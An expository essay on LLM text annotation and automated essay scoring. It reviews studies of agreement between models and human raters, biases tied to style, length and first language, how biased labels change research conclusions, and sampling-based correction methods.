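Two models can also be equally accurate without giving the same labels. If only the original model were right about 15 texts and only the backup were right about another 15, their accuracy would be identical, but they would disagree on a fifth of the sample. The backup's errors might fall mostly on one dialect or one party, and an overall comparison wouldn't show it.

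Using an open-weight model from the start avoids most of these problems, though a few labels may still differ between computers. When Mamaev and colleagues reran Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 on a second platform, about 1% of the labels changed.

### Agreement between models

Choosing a different LLM can matter much more than rewording the prompt. Messing had three LLMs judge whether 141 chatbot responses were safe, using several versions of the prompt, and estimated how much each choice contributed to the uncertainty of the average rating. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and disagreements between judges about particular responses added 16.7%.

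Prompt wording by itself accounted for less than 0.5% of the variation in ratings, but another 12.4% came from differences in how wording affected each judge. A prompt version that makes one LLM stricter may make another more lenient, so the effects partly cancel in the average. A researcher who used only one LLM would see how wording affects that LLM but miss the largest source of variation. The percentages depend on this set of judges and responses. About 94% of the ratings were "safe", and most of the variation came from a few borderline responses.

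Agreement looks far better when a test leaves out borderline cases. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) tested 59 LLMs on sorting 1,000 synthetic posts about academic research into categories such as praise, criticism and sarcasm. The best cheap models matched the reference labels 97% to 99% of the time. Three leading LLMs had supplied those labels, and Haman checked them by hand, which should have caught obvious mistakes. But the test included only posts on which all three models agreed. Even on these posts, some small models did badly. Llama 3.2 3B matched only 4% of the labels for the hardest sarcastic posts.

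### Agreement with people

The idea that LLMs might replace human annotators spread quickly after Gilardi and colleagues compared ChatGPT with crowdworkers in 2023. Haman reports that ChatGPT did better at labelling the relevance, stance, topic and framing of texts, for about a thirtieth of the cost. Performance was measured by how closely the labels matched those of trained research assistants. *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* reports that the assistants' chance-corrected agreement with each other was 0.88 on whether a tweet was relevant but only 0.63 on its stance. Törnberg then found that GPT-4 was more accurate and more reliable than both crowdworkers and experts at labelling political tweets.

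Later results were more mixed. In the studies that Haman reviews, LLMs did worse than people at identifying how news stories frame an issue and at labelling ethnographic texts, including on features about which people agreed strongly.

Nakamura and colleagues made the most careful comparison so far, partly because they didn't assume that the human labels were correct. The three researchers, all doctoral students, labelled 100 texts for each of their 14 tasks without discussing them. Thirteen LLMs, the newest being GPT-5.5 from April 2026, applied the same codebooks. The table gives the average alpha, excluding Mistral 7B, the oldest and weakest model.

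| Tasks | People with each other | LLMs with people |
|---|---|---|
| Seven on which people agreed more | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Seven on which people agreed less | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

On the harder tasks, the LLMs agreed with people slightly more than the people agreed with each other. This can happen for the same reason that a trained classifier can exceed the agreement between its annotators.

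People and LLMs also had trouble with the same texts. On the seven clearer tasks, when two of the three people agreed about a text, the LLMs matched the third person 89% of the time. When the two disagreed, the figure fell to 66%. Two LLMs drawn at random gave different labels to about 8% of the texts on which the people were unanimous and 25% of those on which the people disagreed.

If the texts and codebooks cause much of the disagreement, a clearer codebook should help LLMs as well as people. The rewritten codebook had raised the alpha between the three people to 0.64. When several LLMs used it, their alphas with those people were between 0.54 and 0.64. But Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B did worse with the new version, perhaps because the longer instructions were too complicated for them.

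Nakamura and colleagues conclude that quality gives little reason to prefer attentive people to recent LLMs. That seems broadly right for tasks like these, but the standard of comparison was low. The three people had no training or practice on the tasks, and the researchers acknowledge that a trained team would probably agree more. An LLM that matches the alpha of 0.61 is still below the usual minimum of 0.667, and many journals would question that level of agreement.

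The samples were also small. In four tasks, fewer than 14% of the labels were positive, so changing a single label in a sample of 100 texts can noticeably change alpha. GPT-5.5, one of the models tested, had helped draft the codebooks, which might have made them easier for LLMs to apply.

Follow-up tests resolve some of these doubts. The researchers repeated the comparison using detailed codebooks from three other projects, which neither they nor GPT-5.5 had drafted. On reports about political violence in Pakistan, sorted into 12 categories, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached alphas of 0.64 and 0.67 with the original labels, while the three doctoral students averaged 0.46. On the other two projects, the best LLMs agreed with the original annotators about as well as those annotators agreed with each other.

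The researchers also had five specialists label 20 texts from each of two of the 14 tasks. The specialists agreed with each other 93% of the time on texts where the LLMs had mostly agreed, but only 60% of the time on texts that had divided the LLMs. Expertise did not remove the difficulty of labeling those texts, although 20 texts per task is a very small sample.

A larger problem is that agreement is the wrong measure for detecting bias. Suppose two people each mark 30 of 100 texts as hostile and disagree on 20, with ten disagreements in each direction. An LLM marks all 40 texts that either person marked, plus ten more. It also disagrees with each person on 20 texts, so its agreement with each of them is 80%, the same as their agreement with each other. Its alpha with each person is 0.59, which is higher than the 0.53 between the two people. Comparing alphas would therefore make the LLM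 look like the best annotator of the three, even though it marks 50 texts as hostile and each person marks only 30. Comparing those totals would reveal the bias.

If people and LLMs are biased in the same direction, even their totals will match. Posts in AAVE are a likely case, given how both crowdworkers and LLMs have labelled them, and a shared bias there would raise the agreement between people and LLMs.

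## Essay scoring and the use of surface features

For decades, testing companies have compared machine and human essay scores, often separately for different groups of writers, so essay scoring offers unusually good evidence about both consistency and bias. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces the field back to Project Essay Grade, a 1966 system that predicted human scores from surface features such as word count, sentence length and punctuation. One of its best-documented successors is e-rater, which belongs to Educational Testing Service (ETS). ETS produces the GRE, a test for admission to graduate school, and TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers.

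### How a feature-based scorer works

A feature-based scorer measures things that a program can count, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. Developers choose the weights that bring the totals as close as possible to the scores human raters gave a set of training essays. A very simple scorer might use the formula

score = 1 + 0.005 × words + 0.5 × vocabulary level − 0.05 × errors

An essay with 400 words, a vocabulary level of 2 and 10 errors would score 3.5. Another 100 words without errors would raise the score to 4, even if they added nothing to the argument.

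*The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014), a collection of ETS studies, lists e-rater's main features as organisation, style, grammar, spelling and vocabulary level. None of these measures whether an argument is sound. E-rater's scores can still closely match human scores, because people who write long, fluent essays with few errors also tend to argue better. On GRE "issue" essays, in which test takers defend a view of their own, one human rater's scores correlated at 0.74 with a second rater's and at 0.79 with e-rater's. On "argument" essays, which ask for a critique of someone else's reasoning, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.76.

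Two added features, which compared an essay's vocabulary with that of other essays on the same question, made little difference. The researchers concluded that content had not mattered much to the human raters. That doesn't follow, because the features measured only which words an essay used, and the raters may well have responded to its reasoning.

Scoring essays on a feature that correlates with quality but isn't part of it favours writers who have more of that feature for other reasons. Suppose two groups write equally good essays, but one has learned to write 80 words more. The formula above gives that group an extra 0.4 points. Fitting the weights to human scores doesn't prevent this, because it makes the scores right on average across all essays, and scores that are too high for one group can offset scores that are too low for the other.

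Writers can also exploit surface features. In a 2001 ETS study, 27 people, including linguistics professors and ETS's own assessment specialists, wrote 63 essays, most of them intended to trick an early version of e-rater. They succeeded in 26 of 30 attempts to get a higher score than the essay deserved. Repeating paragraphs several times worked especially well. ETS later added filters for repetition and off-topic essays.

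### Gaps between groups of writers

Before ETS began using e-rater for the GRE in 2008, its researchers compared e-rater with human raters on more than 750,000 essays. Average scores differed by 0.01 standard deviations for issue essays and 0.02 for argument essays. The researchers accepted differences of up to 0.10 for particular groups, but the differences for two groups were larger. E-rater scored issue essays from China up to 0.60 standard deviations higher than human raters did, and argument essays by African American test takers up to 0.18 lower. In a later set of GRE essays, human scores had a standard deviation of about 0.9 on the six-point scale, so these gaps are roughly 0.55 and 0.16 points.

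Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2014), in *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays*, found almost identical averages for most of the groups they compared by gender, ethnicity and country. Mainland China was again a large exception, but Taiwan was not, although Mandarin is the main language in both places. First language alone therefore can't explain the gap. TOEFL Resources, a test-preparation blog, quotes ETS researchers who offer another explanation, that coaching schools in mainland China have students memorise long passages for the test. A human rater who notices that a passage is slightly off topic will mark it down, while e-rater gives it credit for grammar and structure. If this is right, the human scores were better, and e-rater was partly measuring access to coaching.

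On TOEFL, however, a 2012 study found that e-rater also inflated the scores of students from Korea, Taiwan and Hong Kong, according to The Hechinger Report.

A gap between human and machine scores doesn't show which of them is wrong. In *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, Ramineni and Williamson (2018) considered whether e-rater, the human raters or both were at fault for such gaps on the GRE. They found that the raters seemed to apply conditional rules, whereas e-rater adds up weighted features. A rater might, for example, never give more than 3 to an essay that misses the main flaw in an argument, while in e-rater's score good grammar and a wide vocabulary can make up for missing it. People who write fluently but miss the flaw will do better with e-rater, and people who find the flaw but write briefly or in non-standard grammar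 will do better with human raters. The second case could explain some of the gap for African American test takers, if e-rater counts features of African American Vernacular English as errors.

Human raters have biases too, and a scorer fitted to their scores learns the biases they share. Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, cite Amorim and colleagues, who found that feature-based scorers performed better when trained on data from which the raters' bias had been removed. Removing bias requires a way to recognise it. It also doesn't solve the problem of length, because a scorer trained on perfectly accurate scores would still reward long essays if good essays tended to be long.

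### What "within one point" means

Broad claims that machines score essays as well as people date back to at least 2012, when the University of Akron announced in a press release that essay-scoring software and human graders had "virtually identical levels of accuracy" (quoted in Perelman, 2024). The strength of such a claim depends on how the researchers measured agreement.

One lenient measure counts two scores as agreeing if they are no more than one point apart. On a scale from 0 to 2, a program that always answers 1 is within one point every time. A longer scale makes the test harder, but perhaps less than one would expect. In the later set of GRE essays, the human scores for issue essays averaged 2.97, with a standard deviation of 0.93. If those scores were roughly normally distributed, a program that gave every essay a 3 would be within one point about 89% of the time.

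Researchers on essay scoring more often report quadratic weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and is read on the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha. It weights a two-point disagreement four times as heavily as a one-point disagreement. A program that gives every essay the same score gets a kappa of 0, however often that score is within one point of the human score.

Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, tested an automated scorer on 12,100 TOEFL essays that ETS raters had placed in a low, medium or high band. The scorer was a version of Google's open-weight model Gemma 3 that he had trained further on 480 scored essays.

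| Measure | Gemma 3 | A program that always answers "medium" |
|---|---|---|
| No more than one band apart | 99.98% | 100% |
| Same band | 77.8% | 54.3% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.70 | 0 |

In the first row, Gemma 3 looks nearly perfect but slightly worse than a program that doesn't read the essays. The other two rows show that it was a moderately good scorer.

### LLMs and writing style

LLMs don't need a list of features, so in principle they can judge an argument directly. Evidence on how well they match human raters is mixed. Li and colleagues reviewed 65 studies that appeared between January 2022 and August 2025 and found weighted kappas from 0.00 to 0.97, though most were above 0.30. They did not calculate an average, because some studies reported only their best result while others reported dozens. Most of the studies used GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, which are now old models, but the range is a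 good reason not to assume that a result from one course or test applies to another.

In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) tested whether LLMs can ignore style when asked to. They wrote an answer to each of 20 essay questions, then made three altered versions of each answer that were meant to keep the same content. Two LLMs scored the answers from 1 to 10, with instructions not to penalise grammar, spelling, informal language or writing style. The table shows how much each change lowered the score on average.

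| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The same changes made little difference to scores for mathematics and programming answers, where the LLMs could check whether the answer was correct. An essay has no single correct answer, so style may have more influence on the overall impression. Rewriting an essay in slang can also make its reasoning less precise, so some of the lost points may have been deserved. The study was small and the models are no longer recent, but an LLM may not ignore style even when a teacher tells it to.

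Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, found a possible reason. Language tests often score qualities such as grammar and vocabulary separately. The researchers studied 25 small LLMs that had not been trained to follow instructions. For each criterion, they compared a model's internal numbers for good answers with those for versions made worse in that respect alone. They then added the difference back while the model scored an answer. If the model judged grammar separately, the grammar adjustment should have raised the score of an answer with bad grammar much more than the vocabulary adjustment did, but the advantage was only about 2% of the effect. These models seem to have scored answers mainly on overall quality, even when their scores agreed fairly well with human ones. Larger models trained to follow instructions may separate the criteria better.

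### First languages

Gayed's 12,100 essays came from speakers of 11 first languages, with 1,100 for each. To compare writers of similar ability, he looked at the scores within each ETS band. Speakers of European languages scored higher than speakers of East Asian languages in every band, by 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 5 for medium essays, 0.30 for high ones and 0.21 for low ones. The table gives each group's average difference from other essays in the same band, in standard deviations, and the share of its essays that ETS raters had placed in the high band.

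| First language | Difference within bands | Rated high by ETS |
|---|---|---|
| German | +0.55 | 61.2% |
| French | +0.32 | 41.8% |
| Hindi | +0.29 | 58.4% |
| Spanish | +0.11 | 41.6% |
| Turkish | −0.01 | 35.8% |
| Italian | −0.01 | 28.5% |
| Telugu | −0.10 | 31.5% |
| Chinese | −0.23 | 25.0% |
| Arabic | −0.24 | 18.1% |
| Korean | −0.34 | 23.0% |
| Japanese | −0.34 | 17.1% |

The number of training essays from each group doesn't explain the pattern, because Korean and Spanish speakers had written almost the same number, yet their differences are in opposite directions.

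Gayed leaves open whether the scorer was biased or had detected real differences in quality within the bands. The second possibility deserves a lot of weight because the two columns in the table have a correlation of 0.94. Each band is wide, and a group with many strong writers will probably have more essays near the top of the medium band. Human ratings are also noisy, so when a German speaker's essay lands in the low band, the raters are more likely to have been too harsh. An unbiased scorer would therefore show some gap in the same direction. The public data don't include the raters' exact scores, so it is hard to say how large that gap should be.

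The scorer might also treat traces of a first language as a sign of quality. That could improve its accuracy on average while penalising strong writers from weaker groups. The scorer agreed with 85.6% of the ETS raters' high-band ratings for essays by German speakers, but only 51.6% for essays by Japanese speakers.

The direction of such gaps seems to depend on the program, so an audit of one scorer is a poor guide to another's bias. E-rater gave students from several East Asian countries higher TOEFL scores than human raters did, but The Hechinger Report describes a newer AI grader that marked Asian Americans down.

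### Consistent marks that miss the best and worst essays

The most detailed test of recent LLMs on university work is *AI in University Assessment*, a 2026 report from OpRaise, a project involving Cambridge, Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan universities. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash marked 761 essays by 125 psychology students, whose universities had already marked them out of 100. The researchers tried 27 prompts for each model and used a fifth of the essays to choose the best one. They then combined the three models' marks, giving more weight to the more accurate models.

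Each LLM was very consistent in its own marking. When they marked 100 of the essays repeatedly over five days, 99% of Gemini's marks, 98% of Claude's and 84% of GPT-5.4's were identical. Their agreement with the official marks was much weaker. The second column below shows how often the combined mark fell in the same degree class as the official mark (First, Upper Second, Lower Second, Third or Fail).

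| University | Same class | Average difference in marks | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 |
| Nottingham | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 |

The LLMs also agreed with each other more than with the human markers, with a weighted kappa above 0.74 for every pair of LLMs. This means there was very little noise in the error equation, so repeating the marking or adding another LLM would do little to close the gap with the human markers.

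One difference from the human marks was that the LLMs gave too many marks near the middle, a bias called central tendency. On average, they gave several points less than the human markers to essays with an official mark of 75, and several points more to essays with an official mark of 50. This persisted even when the prompt described the usual distribution of marks and warned against central tendency. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026) describes the same pattern in a study of 50 bioscience essays marked by two versions of ChatGPT. Gayed's scorer also moved 42% of low essays and 27% of high ones into the medium band.

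Noise in the human marks partly explains why LLMs give lower marks to essays that humans marked highly. Suppose marks average 62 and two human markers' marks correlate at 0.6. Some of the essays that get 75 from the first marker are merely good and were marked generously, so a second human marker would give this group an average of 62 + 0.6 × 13, or about 70. A similar drop in an LLM's marks therefore isn't enough to show that LLMs undervalue excellent work.

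The spread of the marks is better evidence. A second human marker's marks would be about as spread out as the first's. In this example, even the marks of a marker who made no errors would be about 0.77 times as spread out (the square root of 0.6). In the OpRaise study, the spread of the AI marks ranged from 0.82 times that of the human marks, for Claude at Nottingham, to 0.47 times, for Gemini at Cambridge. Noise in the human marks could explain the first figure but probably not the second.

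A narrow spread of marks matters most for students near the top and bottom. If human marks average 62 with a standard deviation of 8, about 16% of essays get the 70 needed for a First. A marker with the same average but 0.47 times the spread would give Firsts to fewer than 2%. The error-free marker would give Firsts to about 10%.

The LLMs also tended to give higher marks to essays that were longer or had more varied vocabulary, more complex sentences or more connecting words. These effects were small but statistically significant, and varied vocabulary had the strongest effect on the combined marks. The human marks had a broadly negligible relationship with all these features, so the LLMs' higher marks for longer essays probably don't just reflect better writing. Noise in the human marks would weaken such a relationship but would not normally remove it. The LLMs therefore seem to have kept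 some of the older automated scorers' bias towards surface features, despite their greater abilities.

OpRaise acknowledges that official marks are an imperfect measure of quality and that two human markers often agree only moderately. Agreement at Cambridge was close to what the researchers would expect between two people. They suggest that the much lower figure at Manchester Metropolitan might reflect different assignments or students, but it might also reflect less consistent human marking. It's hard to distinguish these explanations without several independent human marks for each essay. The near-identical repeat marks don't resolve this, because an LLM that gives higher marks for long words will also do so when it marks the same essay the next day.

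### Where machine scoring helps

Human raters' weaknesses, according to Baumartz and colleagues, include fatigue, gradual changes of standard, and halo effects, in which a good impression of one quality raises the scores for others. Raters also differ in severity, so a student's score can depend on who reads the essay. A program applies the same standard to everyone, and Wendler and Bridgeman describe evidence that this can make scores more accurate.

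ETS researchers used data from 5,950 people who took the GRE writing test twice. They scored one attempt with different methods and checked how often each method's score came within half a point of the score on the other attempt, which was based on at least four human ratings.

| Scoring method for each essay | Within half a point |
|---|---|
| One human rater | 72.9% |
| One human rater, with e-rater as a check | 75.5% |
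| Two human raters | 76.6% |
| One human rater combined with e-rater | 77.7% |

Combining one person's score with e-rater's worked slightly better than combining two people's scores. E-rater's scores also generally correlated more strongly than human scores with other measures, such as university grades and results on other parts of the GRE. This evidence comes from outside the essay ratings, but it's weaker than it looks because the verbal section of the GRE also rewards a wide vocabulary, so a scorer that overvalues vocabulary could correlate well with it.

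LLMs may also be able to replace one of the human raters. Baumartz and colleagues tested 15 open-weight LLMs on 631 German answers about economics and medicine, which people had rated on 103 criteria in total. Replacing one human rater with the best combination of model and prompt maintained or improved agreement on 91 of the criteria. The researchers tried 523 prompt configurations, so a university that had to choose one in advance would probably get lower agreement.

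A method that is more accurate overall can still be worse for a particular group. If ETS had averaged human and e-rater scores on the GRE, half of any gap between them would have passed into the final scores. For issue essays from China, that could have raised scores by as much as 0.30 standard deviations. ETS instead used e-rater only as a check. If the e-rater score was within half a point of the human score, the human score stood. Otherwise a second person rated the essay, and the final score was the average of the two human scores. ETS expected 41% of issue essays and 47% of argument essays to need a second human rating.

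This rule kept e-rater's scoring tendencies out of the final score but required many more human ratings. It could detect a tired or unusually severe rater, but not an error that the rater and e-rater both made, because nobody read the essay again when their scores agreed.

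## What biased labels do to findings, and how far correction helps

Most text labels matter only in aggregate, when researchers count them and compare the counts. If a classifier makes more errors on one group's texts than on another's, the comparison can show a difference that doesn't exist.

### How label errors become a false finding

The share of texts that a classifier marks as angry depends partly on its sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is another name for recall, here the share of angry texts that it marks as angry. Specificity is the share of other texts that it correctly leaves unmarked. Then

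observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Suppose that 20% of the posts are angry on both a forum for nurses and a forum for gamers, and that a classifier finds 90% of the angry posts on each. It also mislabels 5% of the nurses' other posts as angry and 15% of the gamers' (specificities of 0.95 and 0.85), perhaps because gamers also swear when they are pleased. It therefore labels 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 22% of the nurses' posts as angry, and 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.8 = 30% of the gamers'. The share of angry posts seems 8 percentage points higher among the gamers, even though the classifier labels 90% of all posts correctly if the forums are the same size.

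Collecting more text only makes the mistake more convincing, as it does with the small effects of names on sentiment scores. With 10,000 posts from each forum, chance typically produces a difference of about 0.6 points, so an 8-point gap looks beyond doubt.

The whole gap comes from false alarms, which Smirnov and colleagues' bias attribution factor leaves out. False alarms can distort findings a lot when a label is rare, because many more texts could then be wrongly given the label.

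Errors that are equally common in both groups can hide a real difference between them, but they don't create one. They multiply the true difference by sensitivity + specificity − 1. If the classifier had a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.85 on both forums, a real gap of 10 points would shrink to 7.5.

In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) compared the two kinds of error in a simulation where three annotators read the notes of 10,000 patients for signs of a bad reaction to a drug. The true effect of a new drug was 1.0 in log-odds.

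| Simulated annotator | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Makes errors at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of reactions to the new drug, 1% of others | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of reactions to the new drug, 30% of others | 93.8% | 1.43 |

Labels from one of the two accurate annotators would make the drug look safer than it is, and labels from the other would make it look more dangerous. The random errors also made the estimate too low, but only by about as much as the most accurate annotator made it too high.

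Yang and Wang then replaced the human labels in two published studies with labels from LLMs. One study was a trial of a reading programme with 5,494 American schoolchildren, in which trained graders had scored the children's essays. The graders' scores gave the programme an effect size of 0.44, while scores from eight LLMs gave effect sizes from 0.19 to 0.35. The LLM whose scores correlated best with the graders' (0.73) gave only a modest estimate, and the largest estimate came from an LLM with a correlation of 0.65. Closer agreement with the graders on individual essays therefore didn't bring a model closer to their effect size.

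The other study, of Russian state television, had used labels from crowdworkers and found that news reports tended to credit Russian officials with good economic news. Labels from some LLMs reproduced this finding, but labels from others suggested that the reports tended to blame officials for bad news.

### Errors that LLMs share

LLMs can share a bias, so getting the same result from several of them doesn't rule bias out. In *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?*, Stolwijk, Boukes and Trilling (2025) had four LLMs label 2,459 replies to news videos on YouTube, using five prompts, for 20 combinations of model and prompt. They focus on whether a reply was rational. Most combinations matched the human labels about 85% of the time.

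The human labels showed no detectable difference in rationality between replies to satirical videos and replies to other news videos. The labels from all 20 combinations showed replies to satire as more rational, and for most combinations the link differed significantly from the human result. A researcher who used any of several good LLMs could have published a finding that the human labels did not support.

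To test whether the LLMs' errors were independent, Stolwijk and colleagues simulated 20 annotators who each got a random 15% of the replies wrong. In such a simulation, nearly every reply gets the human label from at least 13 of the 20 annotators. With the real LLMs, only about 80% of the replies did. On each of the others, at least eight combinations gave the same label as each other but a different one from the human label. In the simulation that fitted best, the LLMs varied around a shared answer that often differed from the human one. Two combinations that used the smallest model were only 45% accurate, so the simulations don't match the real LLMs exactly, but those two alone can't explain why at least eight combinations made the same error.

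Researchers usually choose the model and prompt with the highest F1 score on a human-labelled sample. Across the five concepts that Stolwijk and colleagues studied, a higher F1 score was not associated with less bias. For rationality, the combinations of model and prompt with higher scores produced results further from the human result. This pattern may not hold generally, because the combinations share models and prompts, and Stolwijk and colleagues chose to present rationality because it illustrated their findings most clearly. Even so, a good F1 score is little evidence that a comparison between groups is unbiased.

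Other biases differ between models. *Two Wrongs, No Right*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tested three small open-weight LLMs on six sets of tweets. Zephyr missed 72.9% of the offensive tweets and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the others. If 30% of the tweets in a collection were offensive, it would label about 10% as offensive. Mistral made the opposite error, flagging 60.4% of the tweets that were not hate speech. In a collection with 10% hate speech, these false positives alone would make up 54% of the tweets.

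On abortion, however, all three models erred in the same direction, labelling too many tweets neutral and underestimating the share opposed to abortion by 24 to 40 percentage points. None of the four prompting methods in the study worked for every model, and telling the models to consider safety sometimes made the abortion labels worse.

Comparing the labels of several LLMs would reveal the difference between Zephyr and Mistral, and averaging them might remove some of it. Neither would help with the tweets about abortion. These models had about 7 billion parameters each, so the size of their errors is a poor guide to the size of errors in current commercial LLMs.

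### How often the conclusion changes

*Large Language Model Hacking* by Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) is the largest attempt to measure how biased labels affect findings in the kinds of research that get published. The title is a play on "p-hacking", which means trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. The researchers had 18 LLMs label texts for 37 tasks from 21 datasets, using several prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. One task was to sort sentences from British party manifestos into economically left or right.

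They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, for example that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They ran each test once with the human labels and again with each set of LLM labels, and counted the LLM result as wrong if its conclusion differed from the human one. The table shows how often this happened for three of the models and for labels assigned at random.

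| Labels from | Found a difference when human labels showed none | Missed a difference | Reversed a difference | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Chance | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

The overall risk is half the sum of the other three columns. It gives equal weight to hypotheses for which the human labels showed a difference and those for which they did not. The best models' risk is 31%, well below the 53% for random labels but much higher than an accuracy score might suggest. In one task, labels with an F1 score of 93 (out of 100) still led to the wrong conclusion half the time.

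Larger models missed and reversed far fewer differences than smaller ones, but they produced false differences just as often. GPT-4o's rate was slightly higher than that of Llama 3.2 1B, a model small enough to run on a phone. Random labels rarely produced false differences, so noise probably doesn't explain the LLMs' rate of about 26%. Errors that were more common in one group of texts than in the other would explain it better. Some of the false differences may also have been real but too small to reach significance with the human labels. The rate of false differences rose to nearly 70% for hypotheses close to the significance threshold.

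The choice of groups may also have raised the rate. About half of the hypotheses compared texts with and without a certain keyword. A word like "Trump" may affect an LLM's label directly, as the substitution tests showed for politicians' names.

Baumann and colleagues also looked for what predicted a wrong conclusion, but all the factors they measured together explained only 15% of the variation. Of that 15%, the F1 score accounted for about 8%, and the choice of prompt for well under 1%. The prompt result covers only whether prompts contained examples and how detailed they were, so other changes in wording could still change a finding.

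Someone who wanted a particular finding could usually get it by trying different models and prompts. When the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one 94.4% of the time. Using only the seven best models lowered this to 69.7%. Readers of the published paper wouldn't know about the other combinations, so Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their models and prompts in advance and report the results from all of them.

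A separate re-analysis of 14 political science studies reached a similar conclusion. Yang (2025), one of its four authors, reports that estimates varied greatly depending on which LLM produced the labels, and that the original findings often changed. According to reading notes, the team used 15 LLMs and more than 300 million labels, and the conclusions changed 37% of the time (*Yang, Wang, Zhou & Xu (2025)*). A change meant a different sign or a different result for statistical significance (companion note, *LLM Choice Changes Research Conclusions 37% of the Time*).

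Two large projects with different methods both found that switching to LLM labels changes roughly a third of conclusions, at least with the models available in 2025. The 37% and the 31% aren't directly comparable, because the 31% is a balanced average of two error rates. The 37% also reflects more than how LLMs differ from people, because trained classifiers had supplied the original labels in some of the studies.

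### When the human labels may be wrong

We can call these changed conclusions errors only if we assume the original labels were right. Nakamura and colleagues reject that assumption because they found that recent LLMs agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. If they are right, a second team of annotators might also have overturned some of the original findings. Baumann and colleagues did not measure how often that would happen, so it's unclear how much of the 31% is specific to LLMs.

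They tried to make the human labels more reliable by removing texts on which annotators disagreed, which left an average alpha of 0.91. But more than a third of the tasks had only one label per text, so this could not help with them. For two politeness tasks, alpha was still only 0.26 and 0.38.

Still, the objection can't explain all of the errors. One task, judging the political ideology of tweets, had objectively correct labels that did not depend on annotators, and it was among those with the highest risk of a wrong conclusion. (A tweet may contain too little evidence for anyone to judge its ideology, but then an LLM's labels are a poor basis for a finding anyway.)

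The LLMs also contradicted each other, so some of their findings must be wrong even if the human labels are unreliable. When the human labels showed a difference, at least one combination of model and prompt found the same difference in 96.2% of cases, and at least one found a significant difference in the opposite direction in 68.3%. So for roughly two thirds of these hypotheses, the LLM labels could support opposite conclusions. The 18 models included some very weak ones, which probably caused many of the reversals.

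The objection is stronger when LLMs agree with each other and disagree with people, as they did about the YouTube replies. The LLMs may have labelled comments on satire too favourably, or the human annotators too harshly. Stolwijk and colleagues argue that noise in the human labels can't explain their results. That seems right for random noise, but a human bias against comments on satire would produce the same pattern. A better test would be to have new annotators label the replies without knowing which kind of video each came from.

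### Correcting labels with a random human sample

If researchers do trust the human labels, they don't need them for every text. They can have people label a random sample, measure how the model's labels differ from theirs, and adjust the result for the whole collection. Baumann and colleagues tested a method of this kind called design-based supervised learning, which Egami and colleagues introduced. In its simplest form, each text gets a corrected label:

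corrected label = model label + (sampled ÷ sampling probability) × (human label − model label)

"Sampled" is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 if not, so texts outside the sample keep the model's label.

Suppose the gamers' forum has 10,000 posts and the classifier marks 3,000 of them as angry. People label 500 posts chosen at random, so each post has a sampling probability of 0.05, and any difference between the human label and the model's is multiplied by 20. With the error rates given earlier, the sample should contain about 60 false alarms and 10 angry posts that the classifier missed. The corrected label is 1 + 20 × (0 − 1) = −19 for a false alarm and 0 + 20 × (1 − 0) = 20 for a missed post. These values make no sense for individual posts, but they give the right total. The correction changes the count by (10 − 60) × 20 = −1,000, which leaves 2,000 angry posts, or 20%.

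If the nurses' forum also has 10,000 posts, the same procedure should find about 20 false alarms and 10 missed posts there. The correction reduces the count from 2,200 to 2,000, so the false gap disappears.

The correction works because each post has a 1 in 20 chance of being in the sample, and if it is, the difference between its human label and the model's counts 20 times. Averaged over all the samples the researcher might have drawn, each difference counts exactly once, so the average corrected label equals the human label, however bad the model is. But the researcher has to know the sampling probabilities, and every post must have some chance of selection, so a sample of whichever posts were easiest to label would not work.

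The correction removes the bias but makes the comparison less precise. With 10,000 posts from each forum, the uncorrected comparison has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points. With 500 human labels per forum, the corrected comparison's standard error is about 2 points, and using the 1,000 human labels alone would give about 2.5. After correction, a real difference of 3 points could easily go unnoticed.

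Baumann and colleagues found the same trade-off on a larger scale. When they combined human labels for some texts with LLM labels for the rest, without correction, they got false differences 30% to 38% of the time. Design-based supervised learning greatly reduced this rate. Confidence-driven inference, a related method, lowered it to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. In this method, people label more of the texts that the LLM is likely to get wrong, and the analysis adjusts for the unequal sampling probabilities. However, correction raised the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points. Yang reports that a researcher needs 600 to 1,000 or more human labels before the reduction in bias is worth the loss of precision.

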